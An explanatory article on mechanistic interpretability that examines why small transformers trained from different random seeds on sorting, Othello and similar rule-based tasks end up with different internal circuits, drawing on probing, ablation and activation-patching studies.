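# Why transformers trained on the same algorithmic task learn different circuits: symmetry, starting weights and training time

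## What is a circuit, and in what ways can two trained models differ?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. Researchers also train small transformers, often with only one or two layers, on tasks that follow exact rules, such as sorting a list, adding on a clock face, or predicting which moves a board game allows. Two of these models can start from different random numbers, both reach near-perfect accuracy, and still compute their answers differently.

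Mechanistic interpretability studies the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs. Much of this work rests on a view described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025): training produces parameters that implement an algorithm, and different parts of the network carry out different steps of it. It is hard to settle whether a second model trained on the same task implements the same algorithm, because "the same" has several meanings.

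### Inside a small transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units into which its input divides. For a model that sorts, each number is a token, and so is the separator that marks the end of the list. After 7, 2, 5 and the separator, the model should produce 2, then 5, then 7. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some tens or hundreds of numbers. From there on every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

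$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a layer can use only what the embedding and earlier layers have put there. Because the embedding and each layer add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can split the final vector into their separate contributions.

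Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has one or more heads that run in parallel, and each head has two parts. The query-key part sets where the information comes from. It gives position $j$ a weight for its influence on position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head adds to the vector at position $i$, which is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. In a sorting model that has just produced 2, the query-key part of a useful head puts most of the weight on the 5 in the original list, and the output-value part copies the value 5 to the current position.

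An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It maps the vector $x$ at that position to $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is a neuron. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

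### Training, seeds and algorithmic tasks

Before training, all these matrices hold small random numbers, the starting weights. Each training step measures the model's error on a batch of examples with a loss (usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands of times. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so training doesn't specify a method for solving the task, and any arrangement of weights that produces correct outputs is acceptable.

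A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. For *PolyPythias*, a set of 45 extra training runs for small language models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the seed to set both the starting weights and the order and packing of the training data. They kept the code, data and settings the same. "Different seeds" therefore usually means that both the starting weights and the data order differ. Some experiments vary only one of these. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked with models from this suite that share their starting weights and differ only in data order. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, varied only the starting weights.

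Sorting is an algorithmic task, meaning that exact rules determine the correct answer, so a researcher can write down candidate methods and check a model against them. Researchers can also generate as much data as they need. Gatmiry and colleagues drew a new batch of 4,096 random lists at each of 60,000 training steps, so a model almost never saw the same list twice and could not succeed by memorising. Models can still solve algorithmic tasks in ways that surprise researchers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that solved modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, with a Fourier transform strategy that its investigators understood only afterwards.

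### How researchers establish a circuit

A circuit is the part of a trained network that carries out a given computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream, and whose edges are the flows of information between them.

The best-known example of a circuit continues repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLPs do this with two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of C also carries the information that B came before it. An induction head in the second layer matches the current B against that information, attends to C and raises C's logit. The circuit includes both heads and the connection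 between them, because neither head can do this alone.

Probing is one of three kinds of experiment that can provide evidence for a claim of this kind. It trains a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while running, to test whether they can be used to predict some property. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn that a complicated probe may itself be computing the property.

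Ablation goes further and removes or overwrites a component, to see what depends on it. Activation patching overwrites a component with the values it took in another run, often on an input that differs in one respect. If $M$ is some measure of performance, such as the logit of the correct answer, then the effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ overwritten})$$

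A circuit is necessary if overwriting it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if overwriting everything else leaves the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

Whether neurons appear to matter for a task can depend on the values used to replace their activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz instead gave the same 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference barely moved, because their activations were almost constant from question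 to question. The model depended on those activations, but on this evidence they carried no information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

A single model can also have more than one circuit for the same behaviour. In a second experiment, on two-step riddles, Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each flip the answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can replicate a model's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. If two different circuits can both pass the tests inside one model, then finding one of them in model A and the other in model B, trained from a different seed, does not establish that the models differ. A comparison needs to use the same search and the same interventions in both models, and to check whether each circuit also exists in the other model.

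### Six differences behind the same accuracy

Suppose models A and B have the same architecture and accuracy. They can still differ in ways that range roughly from superficial to substantive.

| Level | What differs | Example | Same solution family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The weights, with an identical function | B is A with two heads of one layer swapped | Yes |
| 2 | The coordinates of the features | "This number is even" lies along one axis in A and along a diagonal in B | Yes |
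| 3 | The place where a job happens | The previous-token head is in layer 1 of A and layer 2 of B | Yes |
| 4 | The constants in a shared method | Both add on a clock face with waves, but of different frequencies | Yes |
| 5 | The method | A detects a repeated number by sorting, B by counting | No |
| 6 | The answers on unfamiliar inputs | Both sort 16 numbers, but only A sorts 64 | No |

A solution family is the set of trained models that solve a task by the same method. Copies that differ only by a relabelling count as one solution.

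At the lowest level, two models can have different weights but compute the same function. An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads rearranges the weights without changing the layer's output. Neurons in an MLP layer can also be reordered. For any permutation matrix $P$, replacing $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ leaves the output unchanged, so a layer with 512 neurons has $512!$ equivalent versions. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists further changes of this kind inside a single head. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ preserves every attention score because the two changes cancel in the product. Such changes are symmetries of the loss, and the copies of a solution that they generate make up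 its orbit.

Rotated coordinates need a separate level because two models that differ only in this way look different when their residual streams are compared number by number. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tracks some property of the input. Suppose that in model A one layer writes a feature along $(1, 0)$ and a later layer reads along $(1, 0)$, which gives a product of 1. In model B both layers use $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the product is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so the later layer receives the same signal. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change what the model does, provided that every matrix touching it rotates too. Li and Shen show that the rotation is exact once the scaling factors of the normalisation steps have moved into the neighbouring matrices. Models that differ only by an exact rotation therefore also compute the same function.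 Separately trained models will match only approximately, and researchers have to estimate the rotation before they can measure the remaining difference.

Two models can also differ in where a circuit is located. Moving a job to another head in the same layer is the relabelling described above. Moving it to another layer is a change that no symmetry can undo, because the second layer can use the first layer's output but the first cannot use the second's. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how strongly heads attend to the previous token in language models of four sizes, with nine seeds at each size. The heads emerged at about the same time, around 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably more. Trott therefore separates five senses in which two circuits can correspond: by function, by time of development,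 by position, by their relations to other components, and by their geometry in the weights or activations. Two models can match in only some of these senses.

Two models can implement the same algorithm with different constants. For example, two clock-face adders may both represent numbers as waves but use different frequencies. Gatmiry and colleagues saw a comparable difference among sorting models that all relied on both of their attention layers. The way the work was divided between the layers varied from seed to seed.

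The line between a difference in constants and a difference in method is the most debatable, because it depends on how finely one describes a method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any model that fits one also fits the other. They tested this on a task with a known ground truth, in which models judged whether a list of ten numbers was a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four hand-built methods sorted the list and compared it with the expected sequence. Two others relied on counting, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must be a rearrangement.

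Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each method and scored how far the methods could be told apart from the models' internal representations, with 1 meaning that they could not. Models with the same method scored high. The average score between sorting and counting methods was 0.01, but among the four sorting methods it was 0.43, an intermediate score. Whether those four make one solution family or four depends on whether, for example, sorting upwards and sorting downwards count as one method. A claim that two seeds led to "different algorithms" is therefore clear only if the level of description is clear.

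Off-distribution behaviour, what a model does on inputs unlike its training data, is the highest level of difference because an outsider can observe its consequences. A stray error on an unusual input is weak evidence that two models learned different rules, since slightly different constants could produce it. A systematic split is stronger evidence. If one group of models handles every list longer than those in training and another group fails on them, the two groups have learned different rules that agree on the training distribution.

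Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model's output is correct, so it does not distinguish between correct methods. All 600 of Sun and Toneva's models scored above 96%, whichever method they used. More testing does not help, even when it covers every possible input. Addition on a clock face with 113 hours has only 12,769 possible questions, and two models that answer all of them correctly may still use different methods.

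When there are too many possible inputs to check, a model can also score highly and still fail on some of them. There are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose 16 different numbers between 1 and 256, and only 241 of them are runs of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55. A test of a million random lists will almost certainly include none of these runs, so a model that fails on all 241 can score 100%. Gatmiry and colleagues found that one of their two groups of sorting models had perfect measured accuracy on random lists but failed when the numbers were consecutive.

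## What has been found inside transformers trained on games?

Most of what researchers know about game-playing transformers comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row has, in order, an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, black may play on the empty square, and both white discs turn black. The list of past moves determines the position on the board, but working it out takes some effort because a disc can change colour many times.

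### A board recovered from a list of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer. Its only input is a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3. The main version trained on games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good. The training data contained neither the board nor the rules, but Li and colleagues could still train probes to recover the state of every square from the model's activations.

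Those first probes were small nonlinear networks. Simpler linear probes, which only measure how far an activation vector points in a given direction, did badly at telling black discs from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. They instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer, linear probes for mine, yours and empty were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

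A disc that stays black is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" one move later. A linear probe cannot read "black" from this encoding, because it would have to reverse its answer every other move. The encoding suits the task because, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that fit this encoding. Some attend only to moves an even number of steps back, which the same player made, and others attend only to the opponent's moves.

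To find out whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues also edited the board. If $w$ is the probe's direction for "this square is mine", they replaced the residual stream $x$ at each layer with

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. After the edit they contained 0.10. The model's choice of moves does depend on this internal board.

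Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty squares are legal, so the model may not need the full board to find legal moves. Yet editing its representation of the board still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.11 errors. They suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves.

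### Many local rules

Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves played, then the legal moves from the board. It cannot find the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because each board depends on the one before it. Nanda and colleagues note that this would take about as many layers as there are moves. The model has eight layers, and a game lasts up to 60 moves.

Much of the evidence points to many local rules that run in parallel. Roughly, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

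The second half of the computation, from board to legal moves, shows the same structure more clearly. About a thousand local patterns of discs can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Othello-GPT has 610 MLP neurons that each respond almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board. Single neurons in three of the later layers, each tied to one move, detect three quarters of all the patterns almost perfectly. Most of these neurons have little effect individually. Ablating one in the middle layers lowers the probability of its move by about 1.5% on average. In the last layer, ablation instead raises the probability by about 15%, so these neurons hold moves back. One likely reason is that moves in the training games were chosen evenly from the legal ones, so the model does best when it gives each legal move the same probability.

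The evidence is weaker for the rules that flip discs. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes that attention heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. An approximation built on this idea agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. The MLP layers would then only have to apply the latest flips. The thesis tested this by assigning neurons to rules such as "two of my discs lie in this direction before one of yours", keeping only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move, and setting the rest to their average values. In most layers, this worked no better than setting every neuron to its average. The result is only mild evidence against the local-rules account, because the test covered one narrow family of rules and, according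 to the thesis, the code may contain a bug.

The phrase "many rules" is also somewhat ambiguous here. The thousand patterns are largely the same few shapes moved to different squares, and a programmer could generate them all with a short loop, so the model can be described as having one method that it applies in many places at once. Its neurons implement that method in hundreds of separate pieces, and a different seed could divide it up differently.

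Othello may also encourage this kind of solution. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* examines an eight-layer transformer trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions. The model organises its information by row, column and box, the units to which Sudoku's constraints apply, rather than by cell. A few neurons in its last MLP layer detect cells with only one possible digit left. In both games the internal representation follows the rules closely, which gives some reason to expect separate training runs to learn at least broadly similar representations.

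### Two games inside one model

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, made the strongest comparison of board representations so far. They trained a single transformer on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a game they call Iago. Iago has the same rules, but its move names are scrambled, so the token for one square in Othello stands for a different square in Iago.

For each game they trained linear probes on the mixed model's activations, which gave 192 directions per game (64 squares with three states each). They compared matching directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.03, no better than chance. They then looked for the rotation that best carries one set of directions onto the other:

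$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert R\,W_{\text{Othello}} - W_{\text{Iago}} \rVert$$

Here each column of a matrix $W$ is one of the 192 directions. After this rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to partly align even shuffled directions, which reached a baseline similarity of 0.68 after rotation.

Chawla and colleagues also checked that the match matters to the computation. They estimated one rotation for the whole residual stream, gave the model a list of ordinary Othello moves, applied the rotation at one layer and scored its predictions as Iago moves. Their score compares the model's predictions $Q$ with the true distribution $P$ and with uniform guessing $U$:

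$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so $\alpha$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The model predicted Iago moves almost perfectly when the rotation was applied at any of the first seven layers, but without it $\alpha$ was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

The experiment compares two games inside one mixed model, not two training runs. Both games pass through the same weights, so the model can use one board representation for both instead of building two. This reason for sharing doesn't apply to two separately trained models. The experiment does show how different a rotation can make similar representations look. A similarity of 0.03 looks like complete disagreement, but nearly all of it came from the choice of coordinates.

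The same work describes a circuit that would be a good candidate for comparison across seeds. Another mixed model learned ordinary Othello together with a variant that flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line. It uses one largely shared board representation for both games and a small circuit to identify which game is being played. The circuit runs from the MLP in layer 4 through a single attention head in layer 5 to that layer's MLP. Removing the head reduced the signal for the correct game ten times as much as removing the next most important head in its layer. The head also ranked first in all 1,000 resamplings of the test positions. But these resamplings all used the same trained model, and Chawla and colleagues trained every model only once, so it is unknown whether a second run would produce the same circuit, or produce it in the same layers.

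### Do separately trained models agree?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and compared them in seven pairs. They ran the same games through both models in a pair, took the vectors from the final layer and fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. After alignment, the average similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair, the type of game and the fitting method. They conclude that the models learn very similar features of the board.

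That conclusion is probably too strong. All seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set of synthetic games, but Yuan and Søgaard aligned versions trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, the models in these pairs made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so the similarities describe models that had only partly learned the task. The reported scores also lack a baseline for unrelated vectors. MetaOthello's 0.68 does not apply directly, since the chance level depends on the number of vectors and dimensions, but it shows that a high score after alignment can mean little. The scores also varied considerably with the fitting method. For BART and T5 on championship games, similarity was 69% with matched pairs of positions and 85% without them.

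Two models that predict similar moves are likely to have similar final-layer vectors, whatever circuits produced them, because that layer is closest to the output. The models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the seed.

The training games also make a difference. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues mapped how much each square on Othello-GPT's internal board influenced a prediction. They reported dramatic differences between the version trained on random games and the one trained on championship games. Because the two versions differed in training data as well as training run, this comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of seeds.

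*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) comes closest to a proper test. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona trained eight-layer transformers on ordinary Othello and three simplified versions of it, with three seeds for each. In the first version, a disc may go next to any disc of the player's own colour. In the second, trapped discs do not flip, and the third combines both changes.

Brodjian and colleagues measured how well a probe could read the board, and whether changing the board inside the model changed its predictions correctly. One way they did this was to train a small network to turn a board into an activation vector, and then overwrite the model's own vector with the one for an edited board. They scored the result with an edit index:

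$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from the model's prediction to the correct answers for the original and the edited board, counting only squares whose legality changes. A score of +1 means the edit worked perfectly, and −1 means it had no effect. The spread in the last column comes from a slightly earlier point in training than the other figures.

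| Rules | Board readable by linear probe (1 = perfectly) | Edit index | Standard deviation of edit index over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.81 | 0.03 |
| Simpler placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.66 | 0.03 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.93 | 0.03 |

For ordinary Othello, results were closely similar across seeds, and every model had a readable internal representation of the board that controlled its moves. In the main run, Brodjian and colleagues also located this representation within the network. Edits to it worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, and the last two layers hardly needed attention to earlier moves.

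In the third row of the table, the probe scores for the three seeds are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the edit index varies widely. Part of this spread comes from choosing the best editing settings separately for each seed, but with the settings fixed it was still 0.32. The three models may use the board in different ways, or the editing method may be fragile for this game. The second explanation has some support, because an editor fitted to a single point in the game did much better in the main run. Either way, equal probe scores do not establish that models use their boards in the same way. The same problem arises in small models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports a linearly readable board even in a model with one layer and one head, but Brodjian and colleagues note that edits can fail in such shallow models.

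Brodjian and colleagues explain the differences between the games by what a model needs to store. Without flips, under the ordinary placement rule, every game fills the board with the same chequered pattern, so a disc's colour follows from its square and a model doesn't need to store it separately. Tic-tac-toe also reduces what a model needs to store, but to a lesser degree. Nobody can complete a line before the fifth move, so until then a model that predicts legal moves needs to track which squares are taken but not who took them. Once a win is possible, ownership matters, because a win ends the game. The model can then recover ownership from the move list, where the first player's moves are in the odd positions and the second player's are in the even ones. When the rules allow more than one adequate summary of the game, separate runs have more room to differ, but three seeds and a set of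 scores are not enough to establish whether they do.

### What a single run leaves unknown

No published study appears to have trained several transformers on one game and compared their circuits. Most of the detailed studies analyze a single trained model, and some analyze the same one, since Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released. Agreement between studies of the same model confirms a finding about that model, but not about models trained from other seeds. The more recent *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) also analyzes only one transformer, trained on a 6×6 board.

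We therefore don't know whether another Othello model would have the same local rules in different neurons, or a different set of rules that covers the same positions. The second might count as a change of method rather than just of location. We also don't know whether every run develops the endgame shortcut, or whether two models make their rare illegal moves in the same positions.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) made a small comparison of this kind outside games. It trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on a puzzle that requires looking up linked pairs of tokens. In all three, the first useful head connected the two tokens of each pair. After that the circuits were "very different", although each used four heads where three would have been enough. The author worked from attention maps by hand, so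 some of the difference may be in where the steps happen rather than in what they are.

Three runs are also too few to find uncommon solutions. If one run in ten ended in a different solution, a set of three would miss it 73% of the time ($0.9^3$).

### A maze agent retrained 100 times

The largest retraining experiment on a game-like task used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, rather than transformers. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in a small maze. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the line as their only feedback. They differed only in their seed, which fixed both the starting weights and the training mazes.

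They then removed the yellow line and offered each agent a choice between two new objects, one with the right shape and one with the right colour. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most agents in both groups went quickly to the object they preferred. Colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so both preferences were equally consistent with what the agents had learned from.

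The split depended more on how images are stored than on colour and shape as people understand them. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both. To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and measured whether each preferred a green line to a red one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. The rest is unexplained, and because the evidence is behavioural, it does not identify the circuits involved.

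Another 512 agents were trained to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. The seed changed both the mazes and the starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made that agent different.

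## Can the random seed alone decide which algorithm is learned?

In the sorting study by Gatmiry and colleagues, every model saw the same lists in the same order, so differences between the models could not come from the data, as they could in the maze experiment. The models still learned two different methods, so the starting weights alone can decide which method a model learns. How often this happens depends heavily on the rest of the set-up.

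### A spare layer that only some models use

The models had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to sort lists of 16 different numbers. They had no positional encodings, which mark each token's position in most transformers. Sorting depends only on the values, and a model that relied on absolute positions would have no training on the extra positions in a longer list. One attention layer is enough to sort, so the models could learn the task with or without the second.

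Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second layer's attention from each trained model and left its MLP in place. Nearly every model then sorted either every list or almost none. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model single-stage if it still sorts without the second layer's attention, and two-stage if it doesn't. Removing the first layer's attention made every model fail.

The scoring makes the split look cleaner than it is, because a list counts as correct only if all 16 outputs are right. A model that still got 80% of the individual numbers right, with independent errors, would sort only 3% of its lists correctly ($0.8^{16}$). A score near zero therefore shows that a model needs the second layer, but not how much of the sorting that layer does.

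### The same list in both methods

Suppose a model is sorting 80, 50, 95, 65 and has just produced 50. It now has to find the smallest remaining number above 50. In a single-stage model, the head gives high scores to numbers slightly above the current one and lower scores to those further up. If the score fell by 0.3 for each step, the weight on a remaining number $v_j$ would be

$$A_j = \frac{e^{-0.3\,(v_j - 50)}}{\sum_k e^{-0.3\,(v_k - 50)}}$$

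The correct answer, 65, would receive 98.9% of the weight, and 80 would receive 1.1%. If the remaining numbers were instead 51, 52 and 53, the weights would be 44%, 32% and 24%. The head would then pass on a blend of the three numbers, and the rest of the model would have to extract the answer, 51, from it.

The value 0.3 is invented, and the scores in trained models are noisier than a straight line, but the slope matters in practice. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied models with a single attention layer and no MLP and found that models trained on more closely spaced numbers had steeper scores. As the average gap between numbers varied about tenfold, the product of that gap and the slope (measured relative to the size of the weights) stayed roughly constant.

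Gatmiry and colleagues describe the single-stage method as narrowing the numbers to a few candidates and then selecting one. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers on average receive more than 4% of the attention. The MLP layers and the final matrix then appear to select the answer from these. The selection step is a hypothesis, but it fits the observation that these models still give the right answer when their attention peaks on the wrong number.

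Selection fails when the candidates are too close together. The models that scored perfectly on random lists but failed on consecutive integers were the single-stage ones. Training almost never contains long runs of neighbours. Single pairs of neighbours, such as 51 and 52, don't explain the failures, because a random list of 16 numbers between 1 and 256 contains 0.94 such pairs on average ($16 \times 15 / 256$), and a model that always failed on them could not have perfect accuracy.

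A two-stage model can find the number after 50 in two ways, depending on the gap between them. When the next number is 51, the first layer can often find it alone. In most two-stage models, removing the second layer's attention does not affect any prediction across a gap of 1. When the next number is far away, the first layer attends more to the separator and to numbers already sorted, which can't be the answer, and the second layer finds the next number instead.

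At typical gaps, the second layer refines the first layer's result. The first layer's attention peaks on the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second layer's about 99.5%. For example, if 65, 80 and 95 remain and the first layer's attention wrongly peaks on 80, the answer still can't be larger than 80. The second layer can therefore search between 50 and 80, where it finds 65.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number $x$ while the current number was 250. The second layer's preferred number usually lay between 250 and $x$. It rose as they raised $x$ but levelled off at about 300, so the second layer follows the upper bound $x$ only when $x$ is fairly close to 250. When they split the first layer's attention between several numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest of them. This suits sorting, since the correct next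 number is the smallest candidate above the current one.

They also redirected each layer's attention to a wrong number and checked whether the model's answer followed. The 23 two-stage models in this test sorted lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. Redirecting the second layer's attention almost always changed the answer. Redirecting the first layer's attention, along the path that bypasses the second layer's attention, had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

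In two-stage models, the first layer usually handles small gaps and the second handles large ones, but a minority of these models need the second layer even at a gap of 1. The need for the second layer can also depend on the value of the current number. In another test without the second layer's attention, predictions across a gap of 1 were close to chance for small numbers and almost always right for numbers above about 250.

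### Which models sort longer lists

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the models on lists of every length up to the whole vocabulary. Two-stage models sorted the longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage models did not. With $K$ different numbers drawn from 1 to $N$, the average gap is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

For $N = 256$, this is about 15 for a list of 16, about 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256. Longer lists therefore contain more of the crowded stretches that single-stage models handle badly. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a single-stage model spreads its attention over about 8.7 candidates, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage model.

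One layer of attention may be able to learn to sort lists of any length. With two heads in each layer, Gatmiry and colleagues found a set-up in which every model was single-stage and sorted longer lists. Models with only one layer and two heads also sorted longer lists.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ten one-layer, one-head sorting models from different seeds. All ten handled longer lists, so even a single head can be enough. They rewrote each model as a program in a simple language, then deleted every part they could while still matching the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The ten models reduced to two distinct programs with the same computation graph. In the program printed in the paper, attention favours the smallest numbers above the current one, and a second step selects the strongest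 candidate. This closely resembles the single-stage method.

The two studies probably disagree because of their training data. Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of 150, so their models often saw runs of closely spaced numbers. Their models also had positional encodings and were four times as wide as the other study's usual 64-dimensional models. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of 64 numbers out of 256, even single-stage models sorted consecutive integers perfectly, which is evidence that the data matter. The single-stage method therefore fails on longer lists only under particular conditions, including a single head and training lists with widely spaced numbers.

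The spacing between numbers in the training data can also change how heads divide the work. Urdshals and Urdshals trained two-head models on lists of ten numbers and varied the data instead of the seed. When the average gap was about 4.7, the heads split the vocabulary, and each copied the numbers in its own ranges. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied every number while the other lowered the scores of the copied numbers. An unusual circuit in one model may come from its training data rather than its seed.

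### How far the set-up shifts the odds

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose in advance which method the model learned by changing the initialisation scale, the typical size of the starting weights, in one of the two layers. Other settings shifted the odds just as much. The figures in the table come from 100 seeds per setting for initialisation scale and vocabulary, and 70 per setting for width.

| What changed | Setting | Share of two-stage models |
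|---|---|---|
| Starting scale | 0.01 in both layers | 26% |
| Starting scale | Layer 2 raised to 0.013 | 100% |
| Starting scale | Layer 1 raised to 0.012 | 0% |
| Vocabulary | Numbers from 1 to 64 | Almost none |
| Vocabulary | Numbers from 1 to 512 | Most |
| Width of the residual stream | 32 | 100% |
| Width of the residual stream | 80 | 0% |

Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised the share of models using one method from about a quarter to all of them. This may be because the layer with larger weights learns faster at first. However, some of these models sorted long lists less well than usual, and the worst of them seemed to rely too much on the second layer.

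Changing the scale of both layers together had a less regular effect. At very small scales the two methods were about equally common, and at very large scales nearly every model was single-stage. Between these extremes, the more common method varied with the scale.

Vocabulary and width have opposite effects, probably because both change how hard it is to tell neighbouring numbers apart. A larger vocabulary makes this harder and favours the two-stage method, while a wider model has more room to represent numbers differently and favours the single-stage method. In the width experiment, every seed led to the two-stage method at a width of 32 and to the single-stage method at a width of 80. Someone who trained 70 models at either width would conclude that the seed has no effect on the method. The two methods were equally likely only between widths of 60 and 62.

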